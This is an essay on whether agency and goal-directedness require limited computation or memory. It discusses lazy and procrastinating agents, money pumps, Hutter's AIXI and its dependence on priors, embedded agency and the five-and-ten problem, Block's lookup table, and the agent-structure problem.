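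*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* tests agents with an idealised oracle that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. To be consistent, the oracle must give probability 1 to the claim that some agent will eventually press the button. But consistency doesn't fix its answer about any particular agent, so it can also answer, for each agent, that the agent will not press. A commenter on the post suggests that discounting would probably restore good behaviour. Even slight discounting makes pressing now worth more than pressing later, so the first version would have a reason to press.

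In all these cases, the value of waiting *n* steps rises or stays level as *n* grows, but waiting forever is worth nothing. An agent that checks one step at a time therefore never finds a step at which waiting longer is worse.

### Money that cannot run out

Endless money raises the separate question of whether an agent's preferences have to be coherent. The standard argument that they do is the money pump. Suppose an agent owns painting C, and prefers B to C, A to B, and C to A. A dealer offers it B in exchange for C and one cent, and it accepts. It then pays a cent to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. After three trades it has the painting it started with and three cents less. If it started with $100, it could complete this cycle 3,333 times and spend its last cent on one more trade. It would then have B and no money, although it could have stopped after the first trade with B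 and $99.99.

Suppose the agent's money cannot run out because someone tops up its account after every trade. The dealer gets rich, but the agent can still buy everything it could buy before. A money pump can therefore ruin an agent only if the agent can run out of money.

That something need not be money. If the agent wants to hang a painting on its wall, it may never do so, because it always has another trade to make first. An agent can also do badly without cyclic preferences. In an example from the 2009 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, a man has passed up option B1+ and must now choose between B1 and B2. He cannot rank B2 against either of the others, so he can defend choosing B1, even though it is worse than B1+. Unlimited money would make up for that only if it could buy B1+ back.

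Unlimited prizes can even create a cycle where there was none. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine two lottery tickets with infinite expected value. Whatever the first ticket turns out to be worth, the expected value of the second is at least 8/7 of that amount. The tickets are symmetrical, so the same is true in reverse. A buyer pays one cent to swap the first for the second and another cent to swap back. This could not happen with finite expected values, because two positive numbers cannot each be at least 8/7 of the other.

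In another of their puzzles, a bank makes a man infinitely many offers between noon and one o'clock. Each time, he receives ten numbered roubles and burns the lowest-numbered one he has, so every trade leaves him nine roubles richer. Yet at one o'clock he has none, because he burned each rouble at some point during the hour.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to a Dutch book does not show that an agent is irrational in infinite cases. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each attractive on its own, that together guarantee a loss. Their conclusion does not apply to the owner of the paintings, because that case involves only three ordinary objects and three trades.

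Someone who thinks preferences should be coherent can reply that the lost cents only illustrate an inconsistency that is there anyway. Suppose the dealer lets the agent keep one of the three paintings for free. Whichever it takes, it would rather have had another. The agent has lost no money, but its preferences still do not determine which painting to choose.

This reply is right but incomplete, because Hutter's agent would also rather have had another option, whichever one it takes. But each option it prefers is further along a single ranking, and it never wants to go back. Numbers can represent its preferences but not the painting owner's, since A's number would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's.

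Scarcity does help explain why real agents might be coherent. A trader with a limited budget and cyclic preferences either notices its losses and changes its behavior, or goes broke and stops trading. An endless budget removes that pressure. Anyone who predicts that agents will be coherent because exploiters would ruin incoherent ones must therefore assume finite resources, although defining coherence doesn't require that assumption.

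### A deadline, a discount or "good enough"

An agent that always has a reason to wait will act if it has a deadline, but often only at the last moment. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study agents that must perform a set number of unpleasant actions within a fixed number of steps to complete a task. They find that rational agents tend to delay the work. Discounting makes an agent act sooner, provided that rewards don't grow too fast and the agent's discount weights don't change over time.

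An agent can also manage with neither if it accepts an outcome that is good enough. Suppose Hutter's agent accepts any reward within ε of the unreachable maximum of 1. It then acts at the first step *k* for which 1/*k* ≤ ε. With ε = 0.01, it acts at step 100 and earns 0.99, although its life is endless and it gives later rewards full weight. A similar rule would stop the money pump, because an agent that keeps the first painting it finds good enough has no reason to pay for another.

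The choice of ε is arbitrary. Arntzenius and colleagues consider someone whom God allows to choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life levels off, they suggest choosing a very long one, whose value is close to the upper limit. If the value keeps rising in proportion to length, they can't give even that advice without setting an arbitrary threshold, and can say only that a longer life is better than a shorter one. They think the person can still choose despite the arbitrariness, just as a donkey can choose between two equally good bales of hay.

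A deadline limits when the agent can act, discounting changes how much it values later rewards, and "good enough" changes what it will settle for. None of these three remedies limits processing. Hutter's agent already knows what it would earn at every step, and limiting its speed or memory would not create a best option. The problem comes from the rule that one must choose the best option. Vallentyne and Rubio (2019) find in their survey, *Infinity in ethics*, that rules of this kind conflict with other plausible principles in infinite cases.

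It is harder to make sure that the agent will stick to "good enough" when the time comes. At step 100 it could still earn slightly more by waiting, and if it cares about the difference, it has the same reason to wait as before. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate this with Eve and an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat any finite number of pieces, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She could plan to stop after a million, but once she has eaten the millionth, one more would do no harm, so she has a good reason to take it. They argue that if her choice about each piece has no influence on her later choices, it is rational for her to take every piece and lose the Garden. To avoid this, she needs to be able to bind herself to a plan.

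Binding limits Eve, since she must close off options that would otherwise stay open, and someone who thinks agency requires scarcity could cite this as support. But she accepts the limit because she already wants to stay in the Garden, so it serves a goal she had before it. An agent that is really indifferent between 0.99 and anything higher can avoid the problem without binding itself. All policies that act at step 100 or later tie for the top of its ranking, so it can act at step 100 without giving up anything it wants.

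## AIXI: pursuing a goal with unlimited computation

Hutter's lazy agents knew exactly how their worlds worked, but most agents have to learn this. AIXI is his mathematical definition of the best way to act while learning. It is not a program, and it puts no limit on computation or memory. Hutter points out that unlimited computation would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because nobody has precisely stated the problem a driver has to solve. He offers AIXI as a precise statement of that kind of problem.

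### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. For example, a kitchen robot might move its arm and get back a camera image, with a reward of 1 if the cup is on the shelf and 0 if it isn't. AIXI's goal is to maximize its expected total reward over a lifetime of *m* cycles.

AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it considers every computable one. Each hypothesis is a computer program that takes AIXI's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. AIXI drops any program whose output differs from what AIXI observes. Ray Solomonoff had already used weights like these to predict sequences,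 and Hutter added the actions.

To choose, AIXI looks ahead to the end of its life. It considers each action it could take now, each observation and reward that could follow, each action it could take after that, and so on. It then works backwards from the last cycle, picking the best action at each of its own turns and averaging over the environment's possible responses. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the formula, which on one line is

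aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^−ℓ(q).

The round brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- *q* is a program, ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, and 2^−ℓ(*q*) is its weight.
- *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last Σ adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, print exactly the observations *o*₁ to *o*ₘ and the rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₘ.
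- The square brackets hold the total reward from the current cycle *k* to the last cycle *m*.
- Each remaining Σ adds up the possible responses in one cycle, and each "max" picks the best action in one cycle.
- "Arg max" gives the best action itself rather than its value.

The weights don't have to add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same number doesn't change which action ranks highest.

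### Why nobody can run it

The formula covers infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing their next reward. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs, so no computer can calculate AIXI's choices, even with endless time. Even a machine that could tell whether any ordinary program halts may be unable to calculate them exactly, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025).

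The definition of AIXI is still coherent. If AIXI has a finite lifetime and finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, at least one action has the highest expected total reward, whether or not anyone can work out which. This is a problem for the view that an agent with unlimited processing is a contradiction.

Computable versions of AIXI can only approximate it. Hutter's version, AIXI*tl*, is guaranteed to do well only in comparison with agents whose programs are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per cycle, so it can miss better strategies that exceed those limits. Even with these limits, its computation time is of the order of *t* · 2^*l*. If *l* is 400, the length of about fifty typed characters, 2^*l* is roughly 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, more than Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the universe can have performed.

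A computer could also copy AIXI's first moves from a stored table and then act arbitrarily. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a long enough table can bring the computer's score arbitrarily close to AIXI's, provided that later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, copying 90 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score on a scale from 0 to 1. But someone would need to know AIXI's moves to fill in the table.

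### When a risk is worth taking

Suppose only two programs still fit everything AIXI has observed, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when divided by their sum. A safe action gives a reward of 0.6 per step under either program. A risky action gives 1 per step if the 5-bit program is right and 0 if the 3-bit program is right, so AIXI can find out which is right by trying it once.

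For a single step, the risk is a bad bet, with an expected reward of 0.2 against 0.6. But AIXI can use what it learns on every later step. If the 5-bit program is right, it earns 1 on all *m* steps. If the 3-bit program is right, it earns nothing on the first step and 0.6 on each of the others. Trying the risky action first is therefore worth

0.2*m* + 0.8 × 0.6(*m* − 1) = 0.68*m* − 0.48,

while playing safe throughout is worth 0.6*m*. Exploring pays only if *m* is greater than 6. With ten steps left it is worth 6.32 against 6, and with three steps left it is worth 1.56 against 1.8.

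An agent that was told the truth at the start could expect a total reward of 0.68*m*. An agent that has to find out for itself expects 0.48 less, because it has a four-in-five chance of giving up a reward of 0.6. If AIXI is going to find out, it should do so at once, because every safe step beforehand leaves less time to use the answer.

Even with unlimited computation, AIXI has to prioritize between learning and collecting reward because its knowledge and time are limited. More computation wouldn't help, since both programs fit all the evidence. If AIXI already knew which program was right, it would take the better action from the start and never explore. It would still have a goal, but no trade-off to make. If its lifetime were long enough, the reward lost to the trial would be negligible.

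In some of Hutter's other examples, the limit on knowledge is more severe. In one, only one of a large number of outputs earns a reward, as with a combination lock. A four-digit lock has 10,000 codes, and a thief with unlimited computation might still have to try 9,999 wrong ones. AIXI would tend to start with codes that have short descriptions, such as 0000. In another example, the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of 1 for ever or 0 for ever. Nothing indicates in advance which action is better, so no amount of computation can ensure that the agent chooses correctly.

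### What AIXI has no use for

Free computation and memory do make several familiar parts of thinking unnecessary.

| | What it does for a limited agent | What AIXI does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Picks out a few facts to think about | Thinks about all of them |
| Stored plans | Save working everything out again | Works everything out again in every cycle |
| Subgoals | Break a long problem into shorter ones | Compares whole courses of action to the end of its life |
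| Forgetting | Makes room in memory | Keeps its entire history |

Someone watching AIXI might not notice that anything was missing. If the kitchen robot's cup were in a locked cupboard, AIXI would fetch the key first, and an onlooker would naturally call this a subgoal. It would leave the key where it was if the cupboard were open. AIXI would also still need to direct its attention through actions such as pointing its camera, because unlimited computation doesn't give it more cameras.

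Lacking these four things therefore doesn't make AIXI any less of an agent by the behavioural standard. It makes no difference by the stricter standard either, since managing limited computation doesn't give an ordinary chess program a goal of its own. If agency were defined to include managing a limited mind, AIXI would not qualify, but only because the definition itself required limits.

### Who sets the reward

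AIXI's goal is open to the same complaint as the chess program's. Hutter expects people to supply the rewards, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare rewarding a machine to giving food to an animal in an experiment, since the experimenter can't explain the task to either.

AIXI therefore has an assigned goal and fails the stricter standard of having a goal of its own, though not because its computation is unlimited. The formula would also work if the reward measured the charge in the robot's own battery. Leike and Hutter allow for environments that stop sending observations, which they say could be interpreted as the agent's death. But AIXI would avoid death only to keep collecting rewards, and would be indifferent to it if it expected no more rewards either way. An agent with unlimited computation can thus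 have an assigned goal, but AIXI does not explain where a goal of its own might come from.

### How much depends on the prior

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which for AIXI is set by the choice of *U*. Suppose a different language reverses the two lengths in the example, so that the program favouring the risky action has 3 bits and the other has 5. The risky action is now worth 0.8 on the first step, and AIXI takes it even if its lifetime is only one step. Changing the language has changed AIXI's prior, the weights it starts with, without changing its goal.

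The choice of language matters little when predicting a computable sequence of bits, because a different language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. Its beliefs determine which actions it tries, and therefore what evidence it gets.

Leike and Hutter's main example is what they call a dogmatic prior. In the earlier example, such a prior could include a third program, which agrees with the others about the safe action but predicts that one risky step makes every later reward 0. If this program has more than about 12 per cent of the total weight, exploring is never worthwhile, however long AIXI runs. Taking the safe action never changes this, because the third program predicts every safe reward correctly. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy for as long as that policy's expected future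 reward stays above some small amount.

This matters for measuring intelligence as well. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure, in the form that Leike and Hutter use, is

Υ(π) = Σ(ν) *w*(ν) · *V*(π, ν),

where π is the agent's policy, ν is an environment, *w*(ν) is its weight, and *V*(π, ν) is the discounted reward that π can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Nothing in the measure counts the cost of thinking. AIXI gets the top score by construction, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat "Universal AI", the theory built around it, as the endpoint of machine intelligence. But AIXI is sure to come top only if the test uses the same weights that it does. With a dogmatic prior, it can score almost as low as any agent can. With suitably chosen weights in the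 test, an agent that does nothing can score almost as high as any.

Leike and Hutter also show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, *every* policy is the one AIXI would follow under some prior. If any behaviour at all could be AIXI's, then being AIXI doesn't guarantee goal-directedness by the behavioural standard. One reply is that a dogmatic AIXI has a goal but bad beliefs, like a man who wants to live and never leaves his house because he is sure that the air outside is poisonous. An experimenter could often reveal AIXI's goal by cutting the reward for the prescribed behaviour until AIXI had almost nothing to lose and tried something else. But a prior can set that point so low that AIXI never reaches it in a finite lifetime, and then we can tell that it has a goal only from its formula.

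Leike and Hutter regard these priors as unnatural, though nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They also say that dogmatic priors can affect Bayesian learners in general, so limiting AIXI's computation would not solve the problem. They attribute it to a shortage of time. Early rewards count for more, so the agent has to start collecting reward before it has explored enough. Extra exploration helps, but it can require actions that the agent expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward.

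### An agent inside its world

AIXI acts on its environment from outside. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is running her brain. Nothing in the environment can rewrite AIXI, just as nothing in the game can rewrite the player. None of AIXI's hypotheses can include AIXI itself, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

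Real agents are made of the same stuff as their surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents embedded and point out that they are smaller than their world, so they cannot hold an exact model of it. We can learn little from AIXI about an agent that has to fit inside its world. Someone who thinks that agency requires finite resources could go further and argue that only embedded agents are real agents, which would make AIXI irrelevant. But limited size is only part of what makes embedded agency difficult, as a puzzle called the five-and-ten problem shows.

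Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the rules of its world. It searches for a while for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. They show that if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though taking the ten would get it more money.

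The problem comes from the statement *P*: "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.
2. It then gets five dollars, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if *P* has a proof, *P* is true, and the agent can prove this.
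5. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of *P* and takes the five.

An agent with less time to search would have missed the proof and taken the ten, so in this case limited computation is an advantage. But that is only because the agent takes the ten by default. If it instead took the five by default, and took the ten only when it found a proof that the ten is better, the same reasoning would give the ten only to an agent with enough time to search. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about the two payoffs, shortest first, and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. It gets the ten in this simple world, but in a world that behaves identically and is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be misleading.

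Probabilities have a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the probability of getting a given sum *if* it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent with unlimited processing that knows its own program would be certain, since it would know everything that follows from the program. One remedy is to make it occasionally act at random, so that no action has zero probability. But Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her mind. She might still get the job if she stole only rarely and at random, but not if she stole habitually, so experimenting would mislead her about the consequences of stealing.

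AIXI avoids these problems because it treats its action as a free input to the world. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) attributes this protection to an assumption that AIXI's rewards never depend on its own uncertainty about what it will do. In a shared world, another agent could study AIXI and make its rewards depend on that uncertainty.

Formal embedded agents lack a sensible way to reason about actions they won't take, and changing the amount of computation does not supply one. Demski and Garrabrant say that giving up perfect logical knowledge does not remove the problem. People can be quite sure that they will take the ten and still take it, so an agent does not need limited computation to keep it ignorant of its own next move.

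### Putting AIXI inside its world

The most direct repair makes AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and test it in a very simple environment, where the action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule. They don't know whether it would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment.

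A more thorough repair gives AIXI a reflective oracle, the device from the procrastination paradox that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The environments in AIXI's hypotheses can use the same oracle, so they can contain agents as powerful as AIXI. The resulting agent is also easier to compute than AIXI, in the sense that a computer can approximate its choices more and more closely without ever being sure how close it is. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a predictor of this kind can learn rules that cover only part of what it sees. If every second bit copies the one before, it learns to predict the copies even when the other bits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail at this, and that weakness causes joint AIXI's trouble. Kusum's result is about prediction and does not cover action.

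Self-AIXI does no long-range planning. It predicts its own later actions and uses that prediction to choose only its next action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow, and uses reflective oracles to make the agent's model of itself consistent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies self-prediction to worlds with several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues also find that the preference for short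 programs favours worlds in which agents resemble one another, because such worlds take fewer bits to describe.

All these embedded versions still have unlimited computation, and the ones that act still pursue reward. Being part of the world changes what they predict and sometimes what they do, but modeling this hasn't yet required limiting their computation. Self-improvement may be an exception, because an agent with unlimited computation would gain nothing by making itself think faster. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how an agent with a reflective oracle would approach self-improvement, since it is still computationally unbounded.

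## The giant lookup table: agent behaviour without agent structure

AIXI has unlimited computation. A machine with unlimited memory could do almost no computation and still behave like an agent, by looking up each action in a table.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. His target was the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a typed conversation whether he is talking to a person or a machine. Suppose programmers list every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each later remark, it finds one that begins with everything typed so far and again types the next line. Block thinks this machine has no more intelligence than a toaster, however well it talks, because its programmers did all the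 thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

### From talking to acting

Suppose a drinks machine gets one order a minute, for tea or coffee, and warms up whichever drink customers have ordered more often so far. To copy it for 100 orders, a lookup table needs a row for every possible sequence of orders. There are two sequences of one order, four of two orders, and so on, which makes

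2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 2 ≈ 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows.

At one carbon atom per row, the table would weigh about fifty tonnes. The original machine needs only a counter that goes up for tea and down for coffee, and 8 bits can hold any value from −100 to 100.

For those 100 orders, no customer could tell the two machines apart. If customers start ordering tea instead of coffee, both machines switch to tea at the same moment. A bigger table could also handle a change of goal, such as an instruction to warm the less popular drink, by listing the goal in each row as well as the orders. With enough memory, a table can copy any agent's behaviour over a finite lifetime, if the agent has finitely many possible observations. It therefore meets the behavioural standard until its rows run out. By the stricter standard, it has no goal of its own, because whoever filled in the rows chose what they should achieve.

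Block knew that nobody could build his machine, and replied that his argument requires only that it be logically possible. Logical possibility is enough to counter a definition of intelligence based on behaviour alone, but it doesn't establish whether a real system with limited memory could act like an agent without having an agent's internal structure.

### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

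Researchers call this the agent structure problem. In August 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, in the earliest post listed on the *Agent-Structure Problem* topic page of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI alignment researchers. He thought the question still needed precise definitions. He suggested that a system with agent-like architecture has a goal and a world model, an internal representation that predicts what would happen after each action, and searches for an action that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

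Garrabrant did not accept the lookup table as a straightforward counterexample, because it may take an agent to work out what belongs in each row. Printing every possible table would not avoid this problem, because someone would still have to find the good one. His fuller conjecture was that whenever a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. He wanted to count evolution as such a process, which would cover a wasp that always responds to a stimulus in the same way.

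It is very plausible that any such table would in practice have been filled in by an agent, since nobody would get 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows right by luck. But luck is logically possible, so the claim isn't true by definition. The claim is also only about how the table was made. Even if an agent filled it in, nothing in the table is pursuing a goal when it runs, just as a will can distribute an estate after its writer has died without having any wishes of its own.

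Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, asks for a proof that any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. A proof that the system merely behaves *as if* it had these parts "gets no credit". The search process must take in any of a wide range of goals and return a plan, and the world model must take in observations and answer the search process's queries. Each part must be largely separate from the rest of the system.

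Alex Flint objected in the comments that a good agent's parts need not be separate. His example agent starts with a rough plan and repeatedly draws a batch of possible world models, scores them by how well they fit the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit the best ones. In the long run it arrives at the same plan as an agent that models first and then plans, but its memory never contains a model of what it believes overall. It generally needs more computation, and Flint said it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning separate. If this were proved, limited computation would explain why agents have separate parts, although an agent with unlimited computation could have them too.

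### What a limit on length rules out

In 2024 Alex Altair proposed excluding lookup tables by limiting program length. He would run every possible policy in a wide range of environments and keep the ones that do well. Many of these would be tables, so he would then discard every policy whose program is longer than some limit. A table's length grows exponentially with the time it has to cover, so the limit excludes tables, and any policy that remains must produce its good behaviour more compactly. Altair hoped to prove that such policies become more agent-like as the standard of performance rises and the limit tightens. The limit can't be too tight, because a very short program can't do well in all these environments. He did not yet call this a conjecture, since nobody has defined how agent-like a structure is.

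A compact program is also not necessarily an agent. The drinks machine's counter is tiny, but it has no world model and does no search. Altair gives the example of the rule "stay against the left wall", which solves any maze that has no loops. He therefore wants the environments to be varied enough that no such rule works in all of them.

A limit on length can also reveal that a program isn't a table without anyone looking inside it. A table that stores each question and each answer as a separate entry needs at least

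*L* = Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*)

bits, where *m* is the total number of entries and *nᵢ* is the number of times the *i*-th distinct entry appears. If all the entries are different, this comes to *m* log₂ *m*. For a program a million bits long, *m* can be at most about 62,700, or roughly 31,400 questions with their answers. If the program gets more questions right than that, it isn't a table of this kind. It might still be computing a different function from the one we have in mind, if the two agree on every question so far. The result also depends on the definition of a table, since a bare list of yes-or-no answers in a fixed order could fit a million of them into the same space.

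If the world keeps growing, a finite table also eventually runs out of rows and has to give the same default answer to everything else. In the long run, its successes grow no faster than those of a machine that always gives that answer. A system whose successes grow faster than those of every machine that always gives one answer must therefore give at least two different answers in infinitely many situations each. If it also has only finitely many internal states and reads its history one symbol at a time, it can do this only by returning to earlier states, so its states must form at least two loops, one for each answer. This proves that some structure follows from behaviour, but not much, since a drinks machine that warms whatever the last customer ordered has two states and two loops and is hardly an agent in Garrabrant's sense.

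All these arguments assume limited memory, so they don't apply to a table with infinitely many rows. The limit lets us treat behaviour as evidence of structure. A system with unlimited memory can still contain a goal, a world model and a search, as AIXI does by definition, but we couldn't infer them from its behaviour, because a table could produce the same behaviour.

### Do limits create structure?

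Some authors argue that limits cause agents to have structure. Xin Li's *Computation, Condensation, and the Incompleteness Between Them* (2023, revised as a position paper in July 2026) argues that different limits force different structures. Finite time forces reuse, because a mortal agent doesn't have time to solve the same problem from scratch whenever it comes up. Finite memory forces abstraction, because the agent keeps meeting new situations and has room to store only *kinds* of situation.

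An agent with limited time but unlimited memory can store every answer separately in a lookup table, so limited time alone doesn't force abstraction. Limited memory does force it, because a drinks machine with 8 bits, for example, can't store 100 orders and has to keep some kind of summary, however fast it computes. A machine with more memory could keep the same summary, so limited memory is a sufficient cause of abstraction but not a necessary one. As with the chess program, the shortage doesn't give the machine a goal of its own.

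Xin Li also argues that no amount of computation can replace stored answers. For example, an infinite list with one bit for each program could record whether that program eventually halts, and no computer can work this out for every program. This is correct, but the list needs unlimited memory. A finite agent could store only a finite part of it, and an ordinary program could contain that part too. Xin Li accepts that an agent combining memory with computation can't compute anything a Turing machine can't, and says the benefit is that a finite agent can act in time.

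*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) shows how large that benefit can be for someone searching through *N* concepts who can keep only *C* in mind at once. If she sorts the concepts into groups, and the groups into larger groups, she needs about *C* log*_C* *N* steps instead of *N*. For 10,000 concepts and a capacity of ten, that is 40 steps instead of 10,000. The grouping would be just as useful to someone with a bigger memory who was short of time.

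A further reason for abstraction has nothing to do with memory or computation. Xiu Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, points out that an agent can't learn what usually follows a situation if it never meets the same situation twice. If it sees *T* images drawn at random from |*X*| possibilities, the chance that any image repeats is about

1 − exp(−*T*²/2|*X*|).

For black-and-white images of only ten by ten pixels, |*X*| is 2¹⁰⁰. Even among a billion images, the chance of any repeat is about four in ten trillion. The agent therefore has to treat different images as the same for some purposes, for example by grouping all the ones that show a cup. Unlimited memory and computation wouldn't help, because the agent lacks experience. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) attributes abstraction mainly to limited computational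 capacity, but allows that small samples can have the same effect.

Xiu Li also claims that physical limits force any intelligent system to use discrete, reusable symbols that combine like words. Li argues that erasing information releases heat, so an agent with finite power can handle only changes of state below a certain complexity. But at body temperature, the 20 watts the paper gives for a human is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. That limit is far too high to force a system to use anything as economical as language. It also doesn't limit the size of a lookup table, since reading one row doesn't require erasing the others.

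A definition of intelligence can also exclude the table directly. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded" capacity to acquire, compress and use structure, and excludes a large random table. A random table would be useless anyway, but Block's table gives sensible answers, so the definition can exclude it only through its requirements about resources and compression. As with AIXI, building limits into a definition doesn't show that a system needs them to pursue a goal.

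### A world model in every general agent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) derives an agent's structure from what it can do, without assuming any limit on its resources. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and its policy picks an action for each combination of goal and history. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can observe it fully and get from any state to any other. For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

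Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the policy of such an agent can work out how its environment behaves. Suppose a robot has a sticky switch that works 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: by pressing the switch 100 times and having it work at most *r* times, or by having it work more than *r* times. The robot has to show by its first move which of the two it is going for. When *r* is 50, a competent robot goes for "more than *r*", and when *r* is 90 it goes for "at most *r*". It changes over at about 70, which tells the experimenter how reliable the switch is. In general, the error in a probability *P* recovered from the policy is at most

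√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.7, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. The method recovers more accurate models from agents that can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

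An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes is an exception, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is to work. Its policy therefore doesn't have to reveal the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't observe everything and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough for it to hold.

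The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so it applies to lookup tables too. A table that covered enough goals and histories would meet the theorem's conditions, and an experimenter could recover the switch's reliability from its rows. Any sufficiently general agent therefore needs knowledge of the world, whether or not its memory is limited. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could even replace theories in which uncertain resources drove the evolution of such abilities. They add that an animal might have to succeed at its first attempt because failure could kill it. Scarcity may therefore still have played a part.

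Being able to recover a model from a policy doesn't mean that the system contains one as a working part. A reader could work out roughly how far apart stations are from a complete railway timetable, even though the timetable contains no map. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses the model, for example to plan.

A separate world model is easier to change than a table. If an engineer lowers a robot's estimate of the switch's reliability from 70 to 20 per cent in its world model, all the plans that depend on the switch will change. In a table, she would have to find and rewrite every affected row. Wentworth asks for separate parts like the robot's, so the theorem doesn't solve his problem. It does show that any sufficiently general agent must contain one of the three ingredients, information about the world, somewhere. The theorem takes the goal as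 an input and doesn't establish whether the agent searches.

### Are language models lookup tables?

In 2026 the comparison to a lookup table resurfaced in arguments about language models. A model that can do general arithmetic can't literally be a lookup table. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. There are 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ways to pair two eight-digit numbers, so a model that can add any such pair gets about 500 sums right per bit.

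*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), an unfinished note, proposes a looser version, in which a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. On this view, a model should be far better at chess than at "chmess", which is chess with slightly different rules. According to the note, models can also split a rare task into common ones. But a plain table cannot answer a question that is only similar to one of its rows. A system that can use the similarity has already grouped situations into kinds, which is the abstraction that a table lacks.

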